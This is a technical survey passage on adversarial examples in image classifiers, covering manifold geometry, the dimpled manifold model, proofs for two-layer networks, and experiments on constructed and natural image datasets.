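In CIFAR-10, the 216 widest directions have on average about 250 times as much variance as the other 2,856. A linear model of these images would therefore learn about 250 times more slowly along a typical narrow direction than along a typical wide one.

Longer training doesn't help if there are too few examples. In a sample of N examples, a coordinate that is irrelevant to the answer will still correlate with it slightly by chance, by an amount proportional to 1/√N. He and colleagues show that the best-fitting weight on a narrow coordinate with standard deviation σ is then about 1/(σ√N), because a small coordinate needs a large weight to have any effect. With σ = 0.01, ten thousand examples give a weight of about 1, and reducing it to 0.1 takes a million. Stopping early can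 even help, because a weight that starts near zero drifts only slowly towards its spurious value. In their experiments, ReLU networks needed far more data than this formula suggests.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, study the opposite case, in which the right answer depends on the narrow directions. They illustrate this with a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak, which varies much less, separates the rest. A classifier that has learned only a little about beaks can sort every training example correctly with a boundary that passes very close to some of them.

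They prove this for logistic regression and for a two-layer network without ReLUs, on data spread evenly over two boxes that overlap in the wide directions but not in the narrow ones. The number of steps needed to learn the narrow weights grows with the ratio of the two variances, as in the calculation above, but the number needed for the wide weights does not depend on it. Learning the wide weights alone can quickly reduce the loss to a threshold, which is lower when the boxes overlap less. If the overlap is small, training therefore appears to have finished while the narrow weights are still far from their best values. Haldar and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence.

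Haldar and colleagues cite two studies in which removing unused directions with principal component analysis before training did not make networks robust, although it should help if those directions cause adversarial examples. They argue that the remaining directions still differ in variance, so training is slow along some of them and leaves the network badly trained there.

To test this, they trained networks on MNIST for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), although the loss was close to zero after about ten. Resistance to attack kept rising, and rose faster with an optimiser that takes larger steps where the loss is flat. With that optimiser, about 80% of the answers survived changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier study had reported 3.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs gave about 60% accuracy under a standard attack, higher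 than the 47% they quote for adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

These figures are surprisingly good, and the attack itself may account for some of the improvement. It follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to follow when a network has trained for so long that its predicted probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. Attacks that do not use this gradient would be a stronger test. The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each neuron's values across a group of examples. Haldar and colleagues' explanation is that these networks tend to learn a different boundary from among those that fit the data, so even in their account slow learning cannot be the whole explanation.

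With a weight decay penalty of ½λw², the weight along a direction of variance *v* settles at v/(v + λ) times its ideal value, which is one sixth for v = 0.0001 and λ = 0.0005. The penalty helps if the ideal weight is zero, as He and colleagues assume, because it removes a random weight that could only do harm. But if the direction matters, as the beak does, the penalty prevents the network from ever learning it properly.

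### Theorems for two-layer networks

Networks with random weights have adversarial examples before any training. A single random weight vector *w* shows why. In *d* dimensions, w · x is typically only 1/√d of the product of their lengths, because two random directions are almost perpendicular. Moving *x* along *w* by about 1/√d of the length of *x* is therefore enough to change the sign of w · x. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 1/55 of the length of *x*.

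Researchers first extended this argument to fully connected networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove it for convolutional networks, where the distance to an adversarial example also shrinks like 1/√d. A single gradient step finds the adversarial example with probability at least 95%. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on their widths, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. Trained networks are not random, but the gradient argument applies to their untrained components, which are.

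Melamed and colleagues combine the two ideas. They prove a special case of the dimpled manifold model, a proposal from experiments in which the boundary clings to the data manifold. Their network has *d* inputs and *m* hidden ReLU neurons:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x)

Each entry of the weight vectors wᵢ starts at a random value with the standard variance of 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m, and gradient descent or its stochastic version trains only the wᵢ. The sign of N(x) determines which of two classes the network predicts. The main assumption is that all training data lie exactly in a flat subspace, with ℓ directions perpendicular to it. There can be any number of examples, arranged in any way within the subspace.

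The first theorem concerns the gradient of the output at any point of the subspace. Let *k* be the number of active neurons there, meaning those that do not output zero. With probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient that points off the subspace has length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

The proof relies on the fact that the update rule never changes the off-subspace parts of the weights, which therefore keep their random initial values. The off-subspace gradient is then a sum of *k* random vectors, and the length of such a sum is very predictable in high dimensions.

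For CIFAR-10, take d = 3,072. Keeping the 216 components with 95% of the variance leaves ℓ = 2,856. If half the neurons are active, the bound is

√( 0.5 × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072) ) ≈ 0.48

and it fails with a probability below 10⁻⁷⁷. A matching upper bound is twice as large, about 0.96. Consider an image with a score of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of 3 to 6 units off the subspace would change the answer. An input whose coordinates are all around 1 has a length of about 55, so the step would be roughly a tenth of that or less.

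The gradient changes as the network input moves, however, because neurons switch on and off. A second theorem therefore constructs an explicit perturbation by adding up the untrained parts of the weight vectors, with a plus sign for neurons that push the output towards the wrong answer and a minus sign for the others. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a step along their signed sum raises the input to every neuron in the first group and lowers it for every neuron in the second. The direction is the same for every network input with the same answer, but the length needed differs.

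This theorem strictly limits the network's width by requiring ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With the CIFAR-10 numbers, the right-hand side is about 2,730 for eight hidden neurons and 3,180 for nine, so the theorem covers networks with at most eight. For a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, it would require about 880,000 unused directions, nearly six times the number of values in an ImageNet picture. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of the proof.

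The guaranteed step is also long. If two of the eight neurons are active and push towards the wrong answer, the bound on the step is about 47 times the score. For a score of 3, that is more than twice the length of the image. The result is about what happens as the dimension grows without limit, and its constants are far too loose for a specific network. The gradient theorem applies at any width and is more informative at realistic sizes.

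Both theorems assume the data lies exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, the 2,856 narrow directions still have a little variance, so the weights along them train slowly. How far those weights move before training stops depends on the factor 1 − ηv. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover random weights cause the vulnerability, making them smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that the off-subspace gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m) when the starting weights have standard deviation β. Lowering β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2) reduces the bound in the CIFAR-10 example from 0.96 to about 0.012. Bringing a score of 3 to zero would then take an off-subspace step of more than 240 units, several times the length of the image vector.

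An L2 penalty, the usual form of weight decay, has the same effect more gradually. After *T* steps, the untrained components are multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T. With a step size of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they halve about every 14,000 steps and take about 87,000 steps to reach the same low bound. Whether a normally trained network gets this benefit therefore depends on the length of training.

In experiments that went beyond their theorems, Melamed and colleagues placed seven points on a line in a plane and trained both layers of a width-100 network on them. With default settings, the boundary passed close to the line on either side. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding a penalty, moved the boundary much farther away. A five-layer network behaved the same way.

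They also trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made both attacks off the subspace and unrestricted attacks harder, but had little effect on attacks restricted to the subspace. Reducing the weights left over from initialization therefore seems not to help with errors within the data subspace.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that weight decay can make deeper networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, and an attacker can then use one property to disturb another. Weight decay tends to squeeze activations into fewer dimensions, which makes the overlaps worse. The paper reports experiments with vision transformers on CIFAR-10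 under increasing weight decay. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the weights off a fixed data subspace, but a penalty that fixes one cause of adversarial examples may strengthen another.

### How densely the data must lie

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ask how many training points different kinds of learner need to guarantee correct classification near the manifold, whereas the proofs so far concern gradient descent. In one of their examples, each of two classes occupies a flat *k*-dimensional sheet, and the sheets are parallel and two units apart. The best boundary runs halfway between them. A classifier must correctly classify every point within a distance ε of either sheet.

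Consider a test point that is ε above one sheet and whose nearest training point on that sheet is δ away sideways. The two points are √(ε² + δ²) apart. A learner that is correct only within balls of radius 1 around its training points gets the test point right only if this distance is at most 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²). A nearest-neighbour classifier gets it right as long as this distance is smaller than the distance to the other sheet, which is 2 − ε, so δ can be anything below 2√(1 − ε).

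For ε = 0.5, the permitted gaps are 0.87 and 1.41. The number of points needed to cover a *k*-dimensional sheet grows like (1/δ)^*k*, so for 20-dimensional sheets the ball-based learner needs about 18,000 times as many training points. For any ε up to 1, the ratio of training points is at least 2^(*k*/2).

The dimension of the surrounding space has no effect on this ratio, but it does affect how many balls are needed to cover the tube around the data. In the earlier example of a two-dimensional sheet in 4,096 dimensions, covering the tube took over a thousand times as many balls as covering the data. For a flat 20-dimensional set with sides of the same length, the factor is at least 10²¹. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the ball-based learner as a model of adversarial training and conclude that realistic amounts of data cannot make that method safe by coverage alone. The model is pessimistic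 because it lets the learner answer arbitrarily outside the balls, whereas a real network's answers there depend on the same weights as its answers inside.

### Confidence far from the data

A network could in principle signal that it is outside familiar territory by giving every answer a similar probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks generally do the opposite. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. A ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class *k* at the point αx is

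α(Vₖ · x) + aₖ

where Vₖ and aₖ are constants for that region. As α grows, the class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction *x*, provided that no two classes have identical slopes Vₖ in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

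The three-neuron network behaves this way if its score is the logarithm of the odds of A against B. At the input (2, 1), the score is −1 and the probability of B is 73%. Multiplying the input by ten gives (20, 10) and a score of −19, so the probability of A is about six in a billion. Along the ray through (1, 2), where there were no training data, the score at (α, 2α) is 1 + (*c* − 3)α for α of at least 1. As α grows, the architecture makes the probability of one class approach 1, and the untrained weight *c* determines which class. It is B if *c* is 0 and A if *c* is 5.

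The theorem requires an unbounded input space. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. It doesn't directly apply to typical language models either, because they rescale each token's vector to a standard size before most computations, including the last one. Lengthening the vector before it is rescaled therefore hardly changes the output.

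A radial basis function network can avoid the problem. Each of its scores is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal, and Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities become almost uniform. Both kinds of network can fit the same data, so the difference in confidence comes from the form of the function.

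One proposed method for image classifiers adds a term to the loss for inputs that are not images. Half of each training batch consists of noise, and the network learns to give every class the same probability on it. Networks trained this way still had high confidence at points close to the noise images. A stronger version searches around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and trains on that point. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also reduced it on other kinds of photographs, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar.

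### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

Random noise rarely causes errors, even though there are so many directions off the manifold, because a random perturbation spreads its length across all the dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, its component along any one direction is typically only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, of its length. If a flat boundary lies at a distance ε from an image, an adversarial perturbation of length ε reaches it, but random noise has to be about 55 times as long before one sample in six crosses.

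Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image. In *n* dimensions, the probability that a sample crosses a flat boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

They also measured how often noise changes the answers of real networks. For pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of each of those images at each noise radius.

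| Noise radius relative to the adversarial change | Bound for one sample, flat boundary | Images misclassified at least once in 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 41% |

Noise is much less effective than an attack, as the theorem predicts. But noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation still succeeds on 41% of images, while the bound for a flat boundary is one in 5,000. One possible reason is that the attack did not find the shortest perturbation. If the shortest were typically about 60% as long as the one found, a flat boundary would produce roughly the measured rate.

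The boundary may also be close in many directions at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary is near each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually also close in the directions between them. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions has about 1/8 of its length in a given 50-dimensional subspace, compared with 1/55 along a single direction. If the boundary were equally close throughout such a subspace, noise eight times as long as the shortest attack would often reach it.

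On the much larger ImageNet images, Sutton and colleagues found that noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation changed the answer on only 2.5% of the attackable images in one network and 1.4% in another. The attack had succeeded on more than 94% of the images. These low rates fit the predicted effect of dimension, though the networks and the task also differed.

The bound needs only a boundary that is nearly flat and close to the image. It does not require the data to lie on a manifold, so the contrast between noise and attacks is not evidence that sparse data put the boundary there. The contrast does explain why testing with random noise can miss the problem and why training on noise is an inefficient remedy. Haldar and colleagues argue that adversarial training works by adding variance along the narrow directions, and random noise also adds variance there. But noise with a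 standard deviation of 0.1 along each of 2,856 directions spreads a total length of about 5.3 across all of them, while an adversarial perturbation of the same length can lie entirely along the direction where the network is weakest. When Sutton and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise, accuracy fell sharply and the networks remained almost as easy to attack.

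## Experiments on constructed data

Nobody knows exactly where the data manifold of photographs is, so nobody can be sure that an altered photograph lies off it. Researchers avoid this problem by generating data from a formula. They then know the manifold, can compute the right answer for any point on it, and can draw as many training examples as they like. This lets them distinguish errors on the manifold from errors off it and see which ones disappear with more data.

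Results on simple data may not carry over to real data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a task with two Gaussian clusters of points, where an adversary can alter the training data so strongly that nearly all the labels are wrong. A classifier trained on the altered data can still reach perfect accuracy on clean test data, but nothing similar happens with CIFAR-10.

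### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training has two phases. In the first few epochs, the decision boundary moves close to the data manifold. It then bends slowly around the training examples, forming shallow dimples that put each one on the correct side.

The main demonstration uses a flat sheet halfway up a three-dimensional cube, with clusters of red and blue points laid out like the squares of a chessboard. The trained network's boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between them. A line of points in a two-dimensional space gave the same result. In both cases, the steepest route from a data point to the other class was nearly perpendicular to the sheet or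 line.

A little algebra shows why such a boundary fits. Let *t* be the height above the sheet, and suppose that near the sheet the network's score is

s = h(x, y) + G·t

with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. Every training example has t = 0, so *G* is as free as the weight *c* in the three-neuron network. The boundary lies at the height t = −h/G. If *h* is 1 at the red clusters and −1 at the blue ones, a slope *G* of 10 puts the boundary 0.1 below the red clusters and 0.1 above the blue ones. A smaller slope makes the dimples deeper, and a slope of zero gives vertical walls.

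Shamir and colleagues think that training itself makes the slope steep. When an example is on the wrong side, gradient descent pushes the boundary mostly up or down, and a steep slope lets a gently bent boundary separate neighbours of opposite classes. In the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, the slope remains from the random starting weights. The demonstration doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Its network has 4,000 hidden neurons with fixed random output weights, and standard starting weights would typically give it a slope of around 10 before training. But training can also change the slope, because every example has a height of 0.5, which makes the weight on that coordinate act like an extra constant.

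To look for the two phases in real images, they tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet50, a deep convolutional network. The distance fell quickly over the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the boundary was already close before training, as expected of a random network in so many dimensions, and an average distance cannot show whether the boundary has dimples.

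### Distances on natural images

Shamir and colleagues also compared attacks on and off the manifold for real images. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Small changes to the code give the directions along the manifold. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks.

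Shamir and colleagues used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most favours a wrong answer while keeping the total change within a limit. They ran it without restriction, then only along the manifold, then only off it. The table gives the average distances they measured. Its last two columns compare the on-manifold distance with the unrestricted one and give the ratio expected by chance.

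| Dataset | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | Measured ratio | Chance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Adversarial perturbations restricted to directions off the manifold are almost as short as unrestricted ones, while those restricted to the manifold are about four to six times longer. But most directions are off the manifold, so some difference would arise even if the score's gradient pointed in a random direction. Its component along a *k*-dimensional manifold in *n*-dimensional space would then have only √(k/n) of the gradient's full length, and an on-manifold perturbation would have to be √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one. The measured ratio exceeds √(n/k) only for CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern in the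 angles of the unrestricted perturbations.

So the measurements give little support to the idea that networks develop especially steep slopes off the manifold, but they do support the weaker geometric claim. A classifier that responded only to an image's position on the manifold would have a ratio of 1, because none of its gradient would point off the manifold. These networks had most of their gradient in those off-manifold directions, which supposedly don't matter.

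The estimate of the manifold was also rough. For CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of a successful attack. For ImageNet, the ratio was about 260. The directions may still be approximately right, since the on-manifold attacks made recognisable changes, such as adding a loop to a 7 to turn it into a 9 or giving a plane a bird's colours.

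### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated their own images in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, so they did not have to estimate the manifold. Each 60-by-60-pixel image in their SineNet dataset shows a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. For each image, 1,200 random numbers set the sizes, frequencies and phases of 300 sine waves, whose sum traces the curve. The generator then marks 100 points along the curve, checks whether the line through them crosses itself, and shades each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point. The 100 points have 200 coordinates, so the images lie on a manifold of at most 200 dimensions in the 3,600-dimensional pixel space.

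They trained a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of the ResNet50, on 66 million of these images without repeating any, about 55 times the size of the ImageNet training set. The network classified 98.75% of new images correctly, compared with 89.35% for one trained on about 33,000 images. Its remaining mistakes were mostly on hard cases. A very slight change to the 1,200 numbers changed the true answer for 53% of the misclassified images, compared with 6% of images in general.

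An attack that changed the pixels by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. It succeeded on both easy and hard images. Training on 66 million examples had removed nearly all the errors on the manifold but very few of those just off it. The geometric claim predicts this result for any amount of data from the same source.

Kindermans and Staats then attacked the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels. After each attack they redrew the curve and recomputed the right answer, so the image stayed on the manifold. Even the most effective of the nine attack sizes they tried left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger changes did less damage because they often produced curves that were easier to classify. The misclassified images were closer to the true boundary than typical images were. A gradient search can miss errors, so worst-case accuracy may be lower than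 94.8%.

Thickening the manifold had a similar effect. When Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training, accuracy under the 0.15 attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Sutton and colleagues had found noise training almost useless on photographs. It may have worked here partly because the noise was large enough. Its typical component along any single direction is 0.08, about half the length of the attack, so the noisy training images extended well into the region the attacker used. Having unlimited data with exact labels may also have helped. After noise training, the attack was still much more effective than random noise of the same length, and most of its remaining effect still came from its off-manifold component.

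They repeated the experiment at twice the resolution. The same 100 points determine the picture, so the manifold still has at most 200 dimensions, but the space around it grows from 3,600 to 14,400 dimensions. A change of 0.30 in the larger image alters each pixel about as much as a change of 0.15 in the smaller one.

| Accuracy | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| New images | 98.75% | 99.59% |
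| Strongest on-manifold attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Pixel attack after noise training, same change per pixel | 92.84% | 88.52% |

Without noise training, the larger images were also more vulnerable to pixel attacks. The network became less reliable off the manifold even though sharper pictures made the task easier. This is unusually direct evidence that codimension matters, because the curves stayed the same and only the number of surrounding dimensions changed. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to keep working indefinitely as the dimension increases, because the volume around the manifold grows so quickly.

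### Errors on concentric spheres

Adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, as the two classes. Each sphere has 499 intrinsic dimensions and a codimension of one, so the off-manifold explanation hardly applies.

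They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it while keeping each point on its own sphere. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

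A simpler network makes the cause visible. Its neurons square their inputs, and after a suitable rotation of the axes its score is

s = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where a positive score means the outer sphere. The network is right everywhere only if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range. With one million, at least 325 of them did not, although the network again made no errors on 20 million test points.

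Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half 1.1, so every one is wrong. A random point's squared length is split almost evenly between the two halves, so the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the classifier labels the point correctly in both cases. The classifier errs on the inner sphere only if more than five sixths of the squared length falls in the second half. For a random point the probability of this is below 10⁻³⁰, but an attacker can reach such a point from a typical one by moving only 0.36 along the sphere.

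Training longer to reduce the average loss can make this worse. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with all its coefficients correct. Further training reduced its average loss but pushed coefficients out of the safe range, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

They also prove that any classifier with a small error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. Let μ be the share of the sphere that it misclassifies. Among all regions with that share, the one farthest from a typical point is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In *n* dimensions each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator, and even a small cap reaches nearly that far. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

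Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million. Doubling the distance requires a ten-thousandfold reduction in errors.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training-set sizes. Every network with a measurable error rate had distances close to this limit, so its boundary was about as good as its error rate allowed. On this dataset, a few errors remain because the training data are sparse, and the geometry of the sphere places those errors near most other points.

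The theorem explains much less about images, which vary widely in a few directions and hardly at all in most. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covers 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. The error rate alone can't explain why they were about five times closer than necessary.

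Stutz, Hein and Schiele looked for errors both on and off the manifold in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019). According to Kindermans and Staats, Stutz and colleagues used generative networks to learn the manifolds of standard image datasets, then repeated the experiments on data from a known generator to rule out mistakes in the learned manifolds. They found adversarial examples on the manifold, but most of those from unrestricted attacks were off it. Networks that were more robust on the manifold also tended to make fewer errors on new data. Shamir and colleagues report that Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors.

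This fits both of the other experiments. On-manifold errors became rare in SineNet after enough training, and the squaring network made none when trained on 50 million points. These errors occur in the gaps between training points along the manifold. The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but they don't explain why pixel attacks on SineNet still worked after 66 million images.

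### Training on the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that attackers exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image *x*, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the network classify normal images but can mislead it on altered ones.

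To test whether such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, then altered each training image slightly so that the network assigned it to another class. They labeled each altered image with that class, so a picture that still looks like a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on normal ones. In the harder version of the experiment, every class has a fixed replacement, so a network that learned from the visible content would get nearly every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They conclude that the small alterations contain patterns that also predict the class of normal images.

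They support this with a dataset that contains mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until that network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the training image. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a fairly robust classifier. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new classifier had almost no robustness. The choice of data can therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same.

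Shamir and colleagues interpret the relabelled images geometrically, using cats and guacamole as the two classes. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a small distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamole up by 2ε, and the labels are swapped. The new boundary first follows the warped sheet formed by the altered images, then bends away from it by ε to fit the labels. It ends up ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamole, almost where the first boundary was, so the new network classifies normal images correctly.

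They illustrate this argument with a diagram but do not test it separately. Everything now labelled "cat" sits 2ε above the original sheet, and everything labelled "guacamole" sits 2ε below it, so the flat sheet would separate the two groups perfectly. A network with that boundary could not classify normal images, because they would lie exactly on it. The argument therefore works only if the boundary stays close to the warped sheet, even though a simpler boundary would separate the two groups.

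### A copy of the first classifier

A linear classifier shows what the altered images can teach. Let the first classifier have weights *w*, and let each image xᵢ receive a new label tᵢ of +1 or −1. The attack changes the image to xᵢ + εtᵢw. If the new classifier starts with zero weights, one step of gradient descent on a standard loss makes its weights proportional to the average of tᵢ(xᵢ + εtᵢw), which is

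(average of tᵢxᵢ) + εw

because tᵢ² = 1. If the new labels are random, the first term shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, and what remains is a faint copy of the old classifier. That copy includes whatever the old classifier had learned about visible content, so success with random labels is not enough to demonstrate fragile features.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and mutually perpendicular training examples, the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary training except in specific regions. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that wide two-layer networks trained in these two ways make predictions that agree, for any data distribution.

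Fixed replacement labels are a harder test. With two classes, tᵢ is then the opposite of the true label, so the first term points towards the wrong answer. The copy can outweigh the first term only for patterns in which the difference between the classes is smaller than the change the attack can make, and those patterns are fragile by definition. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed this version to rule out leakage from robust features.

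### Perturbations that fool only one network

The two interpretations make different predictions about unaltered images. If the perturbations use fragile features, unaltered images should already vary along the same directions in a way that predicts their class, but they need not vary along those directions at all if the perturbations only shift the manifold.

Shamir and colleagues consider the two views complementary and associate the off-manifold directions with the fragile features. This association cannot strictly be right, because a direction in which normal images never vary contains no information about their class. It can be right if the images occupy a thin region, where a narrow direction can still matter, as the beak does in Haldar and colleagues' example.

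In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran reports an experiment that nearly separates the two interpretations. He searched for perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random weights, still classified the images correctly. He then tested the perturbations on a freshly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment, replacing each class with the next one in the list. The table shows his results for perturbations limited by their total length.

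| Result | Standard attack | Attack specific to one network |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a fresh network in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Relabelled training, accuracy on true labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Relabelled training, agreement with replaced labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Both attacks push nearly every image across the original network's boundary, so the shifted-manifold argument seems to imply that a new network would learn from the images produced by either attack. The new network learned to classify normal images only when trained on those from the standard attack. This favours fragile features as the explanation of the relabelling result.

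The attack specific to one network is also good evidence for the geometric claim. Almost every image has a nearby point that one network misclassifies and another network of the same design, trained on the same data, does not misclassify in the same way, so the training data did not determine how to classify that point. But the standard attack transferred in 82.5% of cases, so the networks also shared many errors, which random leftover weights alone would not explain. Shamir and colleagues call this kind of transfer the main open problem for their model.

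Engstrom and colleagues replied they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. In their view, Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer.

Nakkiran also constructed data without fragile features. The images are either all black or all white, with slight random noise in every pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values of −1 and +1, a simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 that fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of only 0.01. It was still robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. To fit a wrong label, the network has to use the noise to distinguish that image from its correctly labelled neighbours. Here the training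 loss shaped the boundary along the narrow directions and made the network less robust.

A cleaner test of the relabelling result would use data in a flat subspace, such as the projected MNIST digits of Melamed and colleagues, and perturb it only in the perpendicular directions. Normal images have no component along those directions, so no feature there can predict their class. If a new network still learned to classify normal images, the shifted manifold would be the better explanation. In the formula above for the linear classifier, the copied weights would have no effect on normal images. Only the average of tᵢxᵢ would remain, and with fixed replacement labels it favours the wrong class.

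## Measurements of decision regions in trained image classifiers

Researchers can easily find out how a trained classifier labels a picture, even when it is hard to tell whether the picture lies on the manifold of natural photographs. They can therefore map the regions that a network assigns to each class, including the parts of pixel space that contain no photographs. They can also train the same kind of network twice and compare the maps. If only the data determined the boundary, the two networks should agree near the data and could differ anywhere else.

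### The region assigned to a class

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence:

PM = { x : p(c | x) > p₀ }

The image *x* has *D* pixel values between 0 and 1, p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class *c*, and the threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. For the class "cat", the set contains the cat photographs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, and any meaningless patterns that it labels "cat" as confidently.

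To sample this set, they start from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They move the image a small step in the direction that increases ln p(c | x) fastest, reset any pixel value that has left the permitted range, and repeat until p(c | x) passes 0.9. Each noise image yields one sample, and they collected up to a million.

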